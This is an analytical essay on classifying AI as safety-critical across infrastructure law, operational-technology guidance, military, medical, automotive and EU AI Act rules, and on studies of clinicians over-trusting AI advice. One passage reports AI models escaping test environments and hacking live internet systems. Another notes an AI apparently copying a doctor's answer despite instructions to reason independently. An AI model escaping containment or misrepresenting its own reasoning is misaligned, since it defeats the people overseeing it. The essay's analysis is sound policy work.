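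As with safety-critical industries, a reader can tell little about a particular asset from its sector's place on a list. The Congressional Research Service reports that a US database of important assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, by which time it included petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco listed its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York listed subway stations separately. After reforms, a narrower list had 1,404 assets in 2021, with 88 in the top tier. CISA, the US agency that coordinates infrastructure protection, now wants to focus on the "crown jewels", the systems whose disruption would do the most damage, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*.

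### What the label brings, and whether AI should have it

A dangerous plant usually has to satisfy an inspector before it may operate. In the US, being designated critical infrastructure mostly brings offers of help. Johnson lists free cybersecurity software, assistance after incidents, and threat intelligence. Some sectors, such as nuclear power, also have binding rules, but those come from their own regulators. The national cyber strategy of March 2026 includes data centres in the infrastructure to be protected. It also drops the previous strategy's call for mandatory cybersecurity requirements in certain sectors, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out.

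Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, wants the government to make AI a separate sector that includes leading models, the data centres that run them, and the chip industry. The group argues that many services now depend on a handful of models, so one attack could disrupt several sectors at once. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson he expects the government to cover at least the leading models eventually, perhaps within an existing sector such as information technology. He added that the space and cloud computing industries have made similar requests.

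The argument about shared models is strong where users have no alternative. If a leading model went offline for a day, an office that uses it to draft letters would lose some time, but people could die if an ambulance service used it to sort emergency calls and its staff couldn't go back to sorting them themselves. The same sector label covers both uses, so it isn't enough to identify which one needs a backup.

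### When stopping is safe and when it does the harm

Shutting down when a reading is doubtful is safe for the chemical vessel, but on a power grid it can cause a blackout. On 28 April 2025, power stations in Spain disconnected as the network's voltage rose. Disconnecting protects a station's equipment, but it pushed the voltage higher still, and within seconds mainland Spain and Portugal had lost power.

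Some simple arithmetic shows why the two systems need different settings. Suppose a monitoring model estimates the probability *p* that something is seriously wrong. Stopping does harm *S* whether or not the problem is real, and carrying on does harm *H* if it is. It is better to stop when

*p* × *H* > *S*, or *p* > *S*/*H*.

Suppose that stopping the vessel spoils a batch, which we count as a harm of 1, and that a runaway reaction is a harm of 1,000. The operator should stop the vessel if the probability of a runaway is above 0.1 percent. Now suppose that shutting down a substation that supplies a city causes a blackout with a harm of 40, and that running it with a fault wrecks a transformer and causes a somewhat longer blackout, for a total harm of 50. The operator should shut it down only if the probability of a fault is above 80 percent. If the model puts the chance of a fault at 5 percent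 in both cases, the vessel's operator should stop and the substation's operator should keep running. A supplier that sold both operators the same model with the same alarm setting would endanger one of them.

These numbers are invented, and real operators rarely know *p* or *H* that well. They also have options besides stopping or continuing. A grid operator can cut power to one district to protect the rest, and an emergency-call system can send a call to a person when its AI can't identify what the caller needs.

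Some plants must shut down some functions and keep others running to stay safe. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, as designed. But the fuel kept producing heat, and three reactors melted down after the tsunami knocked out power to the cooling pumps. Engineers therefore have to choose the safe response for each function, because categories such as "nuclear plant" and "water utility" are too broad to determine it.

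### Attacks, accidents and what falls between them

Critical infrastructure policy has military origins. The Congressional Research Service traces the idea to the years between the world wars, when British and American theorists thought bombers could win a war efficiently by destroying a few vital industrial targets. President Clinton's 1998 directive on critical infrastructure addressed physical and cyber attacks. Congress passed the current definition in the USA PATRIOT Act, weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a 2003 directive required agencies to guard against "deliberate efforts to destroy, incapacitate, or exploit" infrastructure.

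Safety engineers usually start from random faults and honest mistakes because they learned mostly from accidents. They also tend to have different employers from security specialists, since security agencies study attackers and safety regulators investigate accidents.

The American definition does not require an attacker. A storm can incapacitate a power line just as a bomb can, and policy gradually widened to include natural disasters and accidents. The EU directive explicitly includes both. In the US, the White House now considers this "all-hazards" approach exhausted and wants to set priorities by realistic estimates of risk instead of "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". That is a reasonable way to spend a limited budget, but it could neglect new kinds of AI failure because there is no record from which to estimate their probability.

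Accidents that stop a service without releasing anything dangerous are one of several kinds of event that get too little attention in both critical infrastructure protection and industrial safety. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. There was no attacker, and few of the affected organisations ran the kind of plant that safety engineers analyse.

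Attackers can also target safety equipment. In 2017, intruders planted malicious software in the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. A safety calculation based on random faults would not have accounted for this risk, and an infrastructure specialist might have worried more about lost production than about a toxic release.

AI adds a case that is hard to classify as either an attack or an accident. Johnson mentions AI models that got out of test environments and hacked live systems on the internet. Nobody had ordered the hacking, so plans that assume a hostile government or criminal gang don't quite fit. It wasn't a random fault either, because the software was searching for weaknesses. An operator probably needs both the defences it would use against a human intruder and the kind of investigation that follows an accident.

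### The 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology

Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and traffic signals. In December 2025 CISA and eight other agencies, from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK, issued voluntary advice on using AI in these systems. The advice, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, has four principles: understand AI, consider whether it suits the task, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

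The agencies use "safety" only for physical harm to people or property. They count availability, meaning that a system works when people need it, as part of "security", along with keeping information confidential and unaltered. Their definition of AI risk includes any event that harms the safety, security or function of infrastructure. A shutdown at a pumping station because its AI model had become inaccurate would count, even if nobody attacked the station or was hurt.

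The agencies' most specific advice is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because they can generate plausible but false information. The agencies observe that operators typically use predictive models near the equipment and language models in the business offices, perhaps on data copied from the plant.

For AI close to the equipment, the agencies ask operators to:

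- check first whether an established technology would do the job;
- test the AI away from the live plant before connecting it;
- send data out of the plant network without giving the AI a permanent way in;
- limit active control of equipment by AI without a human in the loop;
- set performance thresholds below which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control;
- add AI failures, and ways to bypass the AI, to their safety and emergency procedures.

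They should also ask suppliers to disclose any AI in their products and to let the operator switch it off, because some devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work.

The agencies' main answer to the conflict between shutdown and continuity is to return to conventional control. They want AI to fail "without disrupting critical operations", and they recognise that each sector has its own safe states. This works only if the older controls still function and somebody remembers how to use them, and the agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose their manual skills. After an AI controller has worked well for ten years, the fallback could be weak, so drills without the AI are probably worth the lost efficiency.

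A worked example in the guidance shows how a plan can overlook stoppages. A fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, cutting downtime by 25 percent and maintenance costs by 15 percent. The company requires reliable predictions, but the only risk it lists is replacing equipment too early. For a hospital or a water utility, a missed warning is more serious because the generator then fails when people need it.

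### NIST's planned profile for infrastructure

The agencies complain that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started work on advice for infrastructure operators. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) proposed a profile, which would adapt NIST's general AI risk framework to critical infrastructure. The profile would help operators tell suppliers what they need and reconcile terms that fields define differently. It would address requirements including predictable behaviour, "graceful degradation" (losing performance gradually instead of all at once) and fail-safe operation.

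The last two can conflict. For the chemical vessel, failing safe usually means shutting down, while a telephone network should keep carrying as many calls as it can. The note lists both but doesn't rank them, and a single profile covering every sector probably can't. The profile could still require each operator to state, for each function, whether the AI should stop, continue at a reduced level or hand over to something else.

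Sheh and Stanley's note includes the example of AI agents that respond to cyberattacks autonomously, within tested limits. On an office network, such an agent can usually disconnect a suspicious computer and let staff investigate later. In a waterworks, that computer may be running the pumps, so disconnecting it could cause the water outage the attacker wanted. CISA's CI Fortify initiative of May 2026 urges operators to prepare to keep essential services running during an attack, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Launches CI Fortify Initiative to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*. To follow that advice, a waterworks would have to decide in advance which controllers the agent may disconnect and how the pumps would run without them.

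## Whether a human decision-maker takes AI out of the safety-critical category

Operators who don't trust AI to control equipment often let it recommend an action and leave the decision to a person. PG&E has this arrangement in mind when it calls its document search at Diablo Canyon a copilot. The case for keeping such advisory AI out of the safety-critical category goes like this:

1. The AI only advises.
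2. A competent person reviews each recommendation.
3. That person can catch the AI's errors.
4. So a failure of the AI cannot itself cause harm.

A human decision-maker sometimes takes AI out of the safety-critical category. If an engineer asks a model why a pump is vibrating, then tests each suggested cause with instruments before changing anything, a bad suggestion only wastes an hour.

In other cases the conclusion doesn't follow, even if all the premises are true. A person who can catch an error may still miss it on a busy night. Some errors also leave nothing to review. When a sepsis tool misses a sick patient, for example, the nurse gets no recommendation to accept or reject. Whether a system is "itself" safety-critical also depends on the definition. If its failure has to lead directly to harm, the system may not qualify when a person makes the final decision. But Diemert and Weber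 hold that contributing to harm is enough, and by that definition a system whose bad advice helps to kill a patient is safety-critical even if a clinician signed the order.

### The military's control categories

The US military grades advisory software by how much depends on it. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, holds that nobody can estimate a software function's probability of failure from historical data. It therefore combines the severity of the possible accident with the software's degree of control into an index from 1 to 5, which sets how much safety work the developers must do. The examples below apply the categories to the chemical vessel.

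| Control category | What the software does | Index if the accident could be catastrophic | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no planned way for anyone or anything to step in safely | 1 | A model that runs the catalyst valve with no separate cut-off |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | 1 | An alert telling the operator to cut off the catalyst now |
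| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent backups | 2 | The same alert alongside separate sensors and alarms |
| 4. Influential | Informs safety-related decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | A comparison of two safe cooling settings |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls safety-significant hardware nor provides safety-significant information | 5 | A payroll program |

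At index 1, developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Index 2 omits the code analysis, and index 3 also omits the design analysis. Only index 5 requires no safety work. If a team skips the safety work required at index 1, the programme manager must either pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting a high risk.

A human decision-maker can reduce the safety work required but can't eliminate it while the software still informs safety decisions. Where an accident could be catastrophic, software that issues an urgent alert gets the same index as fully autonomous software, because an operator who must act at once has little chance to question the alert. This seems only partly right to me, because the wording makes the boundary of category 4 easy to abuse.

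A supplier would naturally prefer its product to be classed as "influential". The test is what happens if the operator does nothing. If the vessel then vents, the software belongs in a higher category, even if the supplier plays down its role.

### When medical advice isn't a medical device

US medical law gives the human reviewer more credit. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four criteria:

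- it doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace;
- it works with medical information, such as diagnoses, single test results and clinical guidelines;
- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient;
- it is meant to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, without relying primarily on the software.

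The last criterion makes the premise about catching errors a legal condition. On 29 January 2026 the FDA issued new guidance on how to meet it, replacing a version that was three weeks old. Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision doesn't qualify, because the clinician probably won't have time to review the basis for its recommendation. For example, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would if the program predicted trouble in the next 24 hours. It similarly distinguishes software that sorts patients with chronic back pain from software that sorts those with acute pain after an injury.

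According to a commentary in the National Law Review, "time-critical" could describe much of healthcare, so makers of tools for time-critical decisions still run a higher risk that the FDA will treat the tools as devices.

Clinicians also need enough information to check the advice. The FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language what data the software uses, how they developed and tested it, and what is missing or unusual in the patient's record. In one FDA example, a program trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites lists follow-up options after a mammogram. It counts as a device because doctors can't see which inputs it used, how independent the test data were, or what drove the recommendation. The FDA does not suggest that the program is inaccurate, and an equally accurate program with better documentation could stay outside the device rules.

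The FDA warns that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice or fail to act because no prompt appeared, and that urgency makes this worse. But the legal test depends on what the maker intends and discloses. The agency suggests usability testing in some cases, but it doesn't require makers to show that clinicians catch a given share of errors.

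For software that reads scans, the argument from human review fails completely. Such software is a device even if a radiologist checks every result.

### Drivers who supervise the car

In driver assistance, the software acts and a person supervises it, so the premise that the person will catch errors matters even more. The usual scale for driving automation comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and corrects it. At Level 3, the system performs the whole driving task under set conditions, and the driver must take over when prompted. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that a Level 3 handover gives an inattentive driver some time to prepare, whereas a Level 2 driver may have to take over immediately.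 Systems that only warn the driver are the closest thing in a car to pure advice, and they are outside the scale because they don't change the driver's role.

The levels of driving automation describe what the driver is supposed to do. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, in the edition on the iTeh Standards site, states that someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. This definition helps assign responsibility, but it is not evidence that anyone is supervising.

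Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, so the driver is responsible at all times, although some owners use it for 95 percent of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that a Democratic member of Congress urged the US auto safety agency in September 2026 to act on misuse of Tesla's systems, including by drivers who fall asleep. Under Level 2, these drivers remain responsible for the car while they are asleep.

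In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) warn that a human operator can become a "liability sink", who takes the blame for outputs they didn't create and may not understand. They treat a program that helps clinicians predict complications of diabetes as safety-critical, even though a clinician makes the diagnosis. If a rule exempts supervised AI, a company can get the exemption by naming a supervisor, even if that person has no realistic chance of preventing harm.

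The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, handles the same question better because, in grading hazards, it bases any credit for human control on the share of drivers who could avoid the harm.

### Preparatory tasks under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has a list of uses that it treats as high-risk, and Article 6(3) lets providers exempt some systems on that list. The test is whether the system poses a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by materially influencing a decision. The exemption covers systems that do one of four things:

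- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people remains high-risk in any case.

AI that only does preparatory work can still change a human's decision. Suppose an ambulance service uses AI to translate emergency calls before a dispatcher ranks them. The dispatcher makes every decision, but if the model turns "he isn't breathing" into "he is breathing badly", the dispatcher may send the ambulance to someone else first. A dispatcher who doesn't speak the caller's language has only the translation to go on and can't catch the error. One provider could reasonably conclude that this system materially influences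 the decision, but another might classify the translation as "preparatory" and conclude that it doesn't.

The provider makes this judgement itself, so outsiders need some way to check it. The Act requires providers who use the exemption to register the system in an EU database. In 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment that would have dropped that duty. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of digital rights and human rights groups, explains that the final text, agreed in May 2026, keeps registration but no longer makes providers publish their reasons for the exemption or the countries where they sell the system. These groups opposed the whole amendment, but their complaint on this point is fair, because a researcher can find out that a company exempted its call translator but not why.

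### What doctors do with wrong advice

Most studies of whether people catch AI errors have been in medicine. In an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*.

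Training in how to use AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

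Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the planted errors scored 73.3 percent. Their top diagnosis was right in 90.5 and 76.1 percent of cases respectively. The scores cover all six cases, so the effect on the three faulty ones was probably larger. If the doctors did as well as the comparison group on the other three, their average on the faulty cases was

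2 × 73.3 − 84.9 = 61.7 percent.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the trial's figures include some who never saw the bad advice. Because the trial had no group without AI, it shows that doctors failed to catch many errors, but not that they would have done better without AI.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded doctors' answers before they saw the AI's advice. The 46 participants, all working in dermatology, answered 16 questions each. They then saw answers from an AI system called CORA, with sources, judged whether the sources supported those answers, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

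In 48 decisions, the doctor had been right and CORA was wrong. The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of these, or 64.6 percent. They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

This is a problem for the FDA's approach, which relies on showing doctors the basis for a recommendation. The sources helped doctors accept good advice, but they also made bad advice more convincing. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the supportive sources at random, so the wrong answers with plausible sources may have been harder to spot anyway. Still, *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations also did not remove the effect of biased advice.

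Time pressure has a less predictable effect than the FDA assumes. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 clinicians a limited time to decide whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A simulated AI gave each clinician 12 recommendations, three of them deliberately wrong, after presenting the rest of the case. In 134 of 408 decisions, the clinician had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. Clinicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one only twice after seeing wrong advice, and they were more likely to be right with the recommendations than with no AI. Late advice did little damage partly because many clinicians never considered it, which also means they could not be relied on to review it.

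### The reply that people also make mistakes

Supporters of advisory AI can fairly object that these experiments plant far more errors than a good product would make. People also make mistakes without AI, and sometimes they overrule a machine at a bad moment. In July 2026, US investigators confirmed that a Tesla driver had overridden Full Self-Driving in a fatal crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). For patients, the comparison that matters is between a doctor working with the AI and the same doctor working alone.

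A human decision-maker often does take AI out of the safety-critical category. The best evidence comes from a Swedish breast cancer screening trial of 105,934 women. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that screening with AI found 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent when two radiologists read each scan without AI. The rate of false alarms was the same. Cancers found between screenings were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, though that difference could be due to chance. Radiologists also had 44 percent less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

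Harmful reversals can also be a small share of all decisions. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists' accuracy fell after AI advice in 0.6 percent of observations, but that figure covers all the advice, most of which may well have been right. In the CORA study, doctors changed a right answer to a wrong one in 23 of 736 decisions, or about 3 percent, even though they gave in to a third of the wrong answers they were in a position to correct. The 3 percent figure helps a hospital decide whether to buy the tool, while the one-third figure shows how well its staff would protect patients if the tool got worse.

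The Swedish result is a strong reason to use AI in screening, but it doesn't show that the AI isn't safety-critical. The software determined whether one radiologist or two would read each scan, so it did more than advise. If a faulty update sent scans showing cancer to a single radiologist without marking the cancers, women could die. The software needs testing even though it does more good than harm, just as a pacemaker does.

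Better AI may even weaken the case for relying on a human reviewer. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 doctors work through difficult cases with a version of GPT-4. The doctors scored 85 percent when the AI gave its opinion before they did and 82 percent when it gave its opinion afterward, compared with 75 percent with conventional resources. The paper gives the score for the AI alone as 87 percent in one place and 90 percent in another, and the difference from the doctors with AI wasn't statistically significant. The AI clearly helped the doctors, but the trial found no evidence that adding a doctor improved on the AI alone. Models have improved a great deal since then, so their remaining errors are probably harder for a doctor to notice.

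The researchers also saw signs that when the AI answered after the doctor, it copied the doctor's answer despite instructions to analyse the case independently. If it does, agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

### Time, evidence and workload

A definition that gives credit for human review should make the credit depend on whether the review works. Three conditions matter most.

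The reviewer needs enough time to check the AI's advice and still act on the result. Reading a recommendation and clicking "accept" may take five seconds, but checking it against the patient's record may take ten minutes. If the patient needs treatment within five minutes, the reviewer can't properly check the advice before acting. The definition should also account for when the advice arrives, because a clinician who has already decided may ignore it.

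To review the basis of an AI's advice, a person needs evidence that doesn't come from the AI. A doctor can examine the patient, and an engineer can read a separate pressure gauge, but the dispatcher with the translated call has only the translation. Citations help only if the reviewer opens them and can tell whether they support the answer, and the CORA study suggests that even specialists often can't tell.

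Workload determines whether people use the time and evidence they have. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites work by Parasuraman and Manzey that attributes automation bias to limited attention. In a hypothetical example, a nurse receives 60 AI alerts in a 12-hour shift, and each takes ten minutes to check properly. Checking them all would take ten hours, leaving two for everything else. If one of the 60 alerts were wrong, the nurse would spend those ten hours finding a single error, and most people would soon start to skim.

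These conditions are easier to judge with a measurement. An operator can plant errors during normal work, with safeguards for anyone who might be affected, and count how many the reviewers catch. Safety engineers could then treat the reviewer like any other protection layer. In the CORA study, doctors who already knew the right answer gave it up 35 percent of the time when the AI was wrong. If a reviewer let through 35 percent of dangerous advice, the review would reduce the risk by a factor of

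1 / 0.35 ≈ 2.9.

The lowest safety integrity level, SIL 1, requires reducing risk by at least a factor of ten. Results from a dermatology quiz can't predict how a chemical company's operators would perform, but they suggest that nobody should assume a tenfold reduction without testing for it. If tests show one, the company could justify a lower grade for the AI. To leave the AI ungraded, the company would have to show that the risk is tolerable even when the reviewer accepts everything the AI recommends and catches nothing the AI misses.

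## The safety component in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, classifies an AI system in a product as either high-risk or not, whereas safety engineers grade functions on a scale. The company that supplies a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check its training data, make it keep logs, let people oversee it, and show that it is accurate and robust enough for its purpose. For AI in physical products, the classification depends mostly on whether the AI is a "safety component". In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of that term, delayed the high-risk duties, and stopped those duties from applying directly to machinery.

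### A definition with two alternatives

Article 3(14) of the Act defines a safety component as a part of a product or AI system that either performs a safety function or endangers "the health and safety of persons or property" when it fails or malfunctions.

Whether a part performs a safety function depends on what its supplier intends. The amendment made this explicit by requiring that the part's intended purpose be to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. The supplier states that purpose in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Examples in the draft include a camera system that stops an industrial robot when it spots a person nearby, AI that detects wear in parts whose failure could hurt someone, and AI that supervises another safety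 system.

An AI system can meet the failure test even if it wasn't designed for safety. Suppose a system adjusts the flame in a household gas boiler to save fuel. The European Commission considers it a safety component if a fault in it could release carbon monoxide or cause a fire or an explosion. A system that only learns when the household wants heat isn't a safety component, because its mistakes would leave the house cold or raise the heating bill.

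The failure test stops a company from avoiding the rules by advertising a dangerous feature as a convenience. The draft applies it to AI that times lift doors for efficiency and to AI that decides where a farm sprayer releases chemicals, since a failure of either could injure someone nearby.

In its draft, the Commission interprets "failure" to include missed detections, false alarms, slow responses and gradual loss of accuracy. A car's vision model that misses a pedestrian has therefore failed, even if its miss rate is within its specification. Engineers' definitions differ on whether this counts as a failure. Purely financial loss and inconvenience don't count as danger. The draft also requires more than a theoretical possibility of harm, but neither it nor the Act sets a minimum probability.

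### The two conditions for products

Under Article 6(1), AI in a product is high-risk if it meets both of these conditions:

1. It is a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or it is itself such a product.
2. Under that law, the product has to undergo a third-party conformity assessment.

An AI system can meet the first condition without being a safety component if it is itself a regulated product. Software that detects sepsis would probably qualify this way, because EU law treats it as a medical device.

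In a conformity assessment, a manufacturer shows that a product meets the legal requirements. The manufacturer can do this alone for simple, low-risk products. For more complex or dangerous ones, a notified body, which is an independent organisation approved by a national authority, has to take part. AI that recommends songs in a toy doesn't meet the first condition, since a bad recommendation wouldn't injure anyone. If manufacturers may always assess a product alone, a safety component in it doesn't meet the second condition, even if a fault in the component could injure someone.

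Some of the listed laws let manufacturers skip the notified body if they follow official European standards. The Commission's draft still classifies AI safety components in such products as high-risk, because the manufacturer's choice of procedure doesn't change the risk. The amendment confirms that manufacturers keep this choice, provided the standards they follow also cover the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. A high-risk system can therefore reach the market without any outside organisation checking it. How well this protects people will depend on the standards, many of which don't exist yet.

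The amendment also added Article 6(1c), under which a product no longer meets the second condition if it needs a notified body only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

### Why the Act covers lifts more directly than aircraft

Annex I has two sections, and a product's section matters as much as its classification.

| | Section A | Section B |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Toys, lifts, pleasure boats, cableways, pressure equipment, gas appliances, radio equipment, protective equipment, equipment for explosive atmospheres, medical devices | Aircraft, cars, motorcycles, tractors, trains, ships' equipment and, since July 2026, machinery |
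| The Act's duties for high-risk AI | Apply directly | Don't apply directly |
| Where AI rules come from | The AI Act, together with the product's own law | The product's own law, once the EU has adapted it |

The Commission's draft gives examples of AI that can be a safety component, including AI that steers a car within its lane and AI that prevents trains from colliding. But only a few of the Act's articles apply to products in Section B. They include the classification rule, a rule on testing in real conditions, and the articles that amend other laws, but not the duties on data, logs and human oversight. Those duties will apply directly to a company that makes AI for lift doors, but not to one that makes AI for an airliner's flight controls.

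This is odd, because aviation and rail are on nearly every list of safety-critical industries and the Act calls its strictest category of permitted AI "high-risk". The reason is that these industries already had detailed approval systems and specialised regulators. The European Union explained in the aviation amendment that lawmakers wanted to bring in the Act's requirements "without interfering with existing governance". The Commission must therefore take the requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes new aviation rules. Article 109 of the *EU AI Act* creates the same duty for rules on motor vehicles.

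Leaving aircraft to aviation specialists is sensible, but "taken into account" is a weak instruction because the Commission could consider a requirement and then leave it out. These provisions also set no deadline for changing the sector rules. Until those rules change, passengers depend on existing aviation standards such as DO-178C, which was written for software with explicit requirements.

### An energy optimiser beside an overheating detector

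Lawmakers added two paragraphs to Article 6 because they thought the original definition of a safety component was unclear and could classify harmless features as high-risk. Under Article 6(1a), AI is not a safety component if it is used only for the "non-safety aspects" of helping users, improving performance, making a service more efficient, automating tasks, adding convenience or checking quality. Under Article 6(1b), even AI used only for these purposes is a safety component if its failure or malfunctioning "would endanger health and safety".

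DLA Piper's briefing for companies, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contrasts AI that saves energy with AI that detects dangerous overheating and triggers a shutdown. Suppose a factory has both on the same steam boiler, and the boiler is large enough to need a notified body. The boiler is pressure equipment, which is in Section A.

The detector's purpose is to prevent harm, so it performs a safety function and is high-risk under both the old text and the new one.

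The optimiser, which raises and lowers the burner to save fuel, is harder to classify. If its worst mistake is to waste fuel, it isn't a safety component under either text. If it could overheat the boiler, the answer depends on whether the detector counts in its favour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the optimiser's faults would overheat the boiler 0.2 times a year, or once in five years, and that the detector misses one overheating in 100. The optimiser then causes an overheating that nothing stops

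0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 times a year,

or once in 500 years.

An engineer can use both figures, but a lawyer has to decide whether the optimiser is a safety component, and the Commission's draft gives some support to each answer. Under its chapter on products, AI endangers people if it causes a product to "enter or remain in an unsafe state". The optimiser does this every five years, even when the detector intervenes. In its examples on gas and electricity supply, however, the Commission excludes several AI systems because separate safety systems keep working.

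Ignoring the detector is the more cautious approach, because the detector and the optimiser might share a thermometer, or someone might switch the detector off after too many false alarms. But this approach would also make a great many ordinary controllers high-risk, which lawmakers wanted to avoid. A company that relies on the detector to keep its optimiser out of the high-risk category should at least be able to show that the two fail independently.

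In most cases, the new paragraphs don't change the result. Before the amendment became law, the Commission had already published draft guidance concluding that saving energy isn't a safety function, but that an optimiser is still a safety component if a fault in it would be dangerous. The amendment mainly gives companies a firmer basis than draft guidance for not treating harmless features as safety components.

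The amendment may have changed how the Act treats AI that endangers only property. Suppose the optimiser could crack the boiler's tubes by heating them too fast, but the boiler stands in a locked room where nobody could be hurt. Under the original text, the danger to property made the optimiser a safety component. Article 6(1a) now excludes optimisation features, and the exception in Article 6(1b) mentions health and safety but not property. A company could argue that its optimiser is no longer a safety component. A regulator could reply that Article 3(14) still mentions property and that a feature which can wreck a boiler isn't limited to "non-safety" aspects, and a court may have to decide.

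### The forklift's emergency brake

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (2026), Ståhl and Romani of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) give the example of a forklift with AI that detects imminent collisions and applies the emergency brake. A colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the AI doesn't recognise the person, and the driver stops just in time. Afterwards, neither the driver nor a safety representative can find out why the AI missed the person, because there is no record to check.

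The brake exists to prevent injuries, so it performs a safety function under both texts. A forklift is machinery, which was in Section A under the original text. The remaining question was whether the brake needed a third-party assessment. The EU's Machinery Regulation lists products that need stricter assessment, including safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A manufacturer could argue that a model which stops learning before sale doesn't evolve, so the original text left some doubt even about this brake. If the brake was on the list, its maker would have had to meet the Act's duties, including keeping logs, from August 2027.

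The amendment moved machinery to Section B. The brake can still be high-risk, but the Act's duties no longer apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the Act's requirements on risk management, data, logs, human oversight and accuracy, and its rules on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The Commission must also keep the level of protection consistent with the Act. This commitment is much firmer than the one for aircraft and cars because it has a deadline and a list of what to carry over.

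| AI system | Original text | After the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Overheating detector on a boiler | High-risk, with direct duties from August 2027 | High-risk, with direct duties from August 2028 |
| Optimiser that can only waste fuel | Not high-risk | Not high-risk, as Article 6(1a) confirms |
| Optimiser whose failure would endanger people | High-risk | High-risk under Article 6(1b) |
| Optimiser that can only damage the boiler | High-risk | Open to dispute |
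| Emergency brake on a forklift | High-risk if on the machinery list, with direct duties from August 2027 | Same classification, but duties will come through machinery law by August 2028 |

### Duplicated rules or a gap for workers

The case for moving machinery is that a manufacturer shouldn't have to prove the same thing twice. A forklift maker already has to show under machinery law that its brake is safe, and under the original arrangement it would also have had to meet the AI Act's own requirements and standards. The European Union cited possible overlaps between the two laws as a reason for the change, and parts of the machinery industry had lobbied for simpler compliance.

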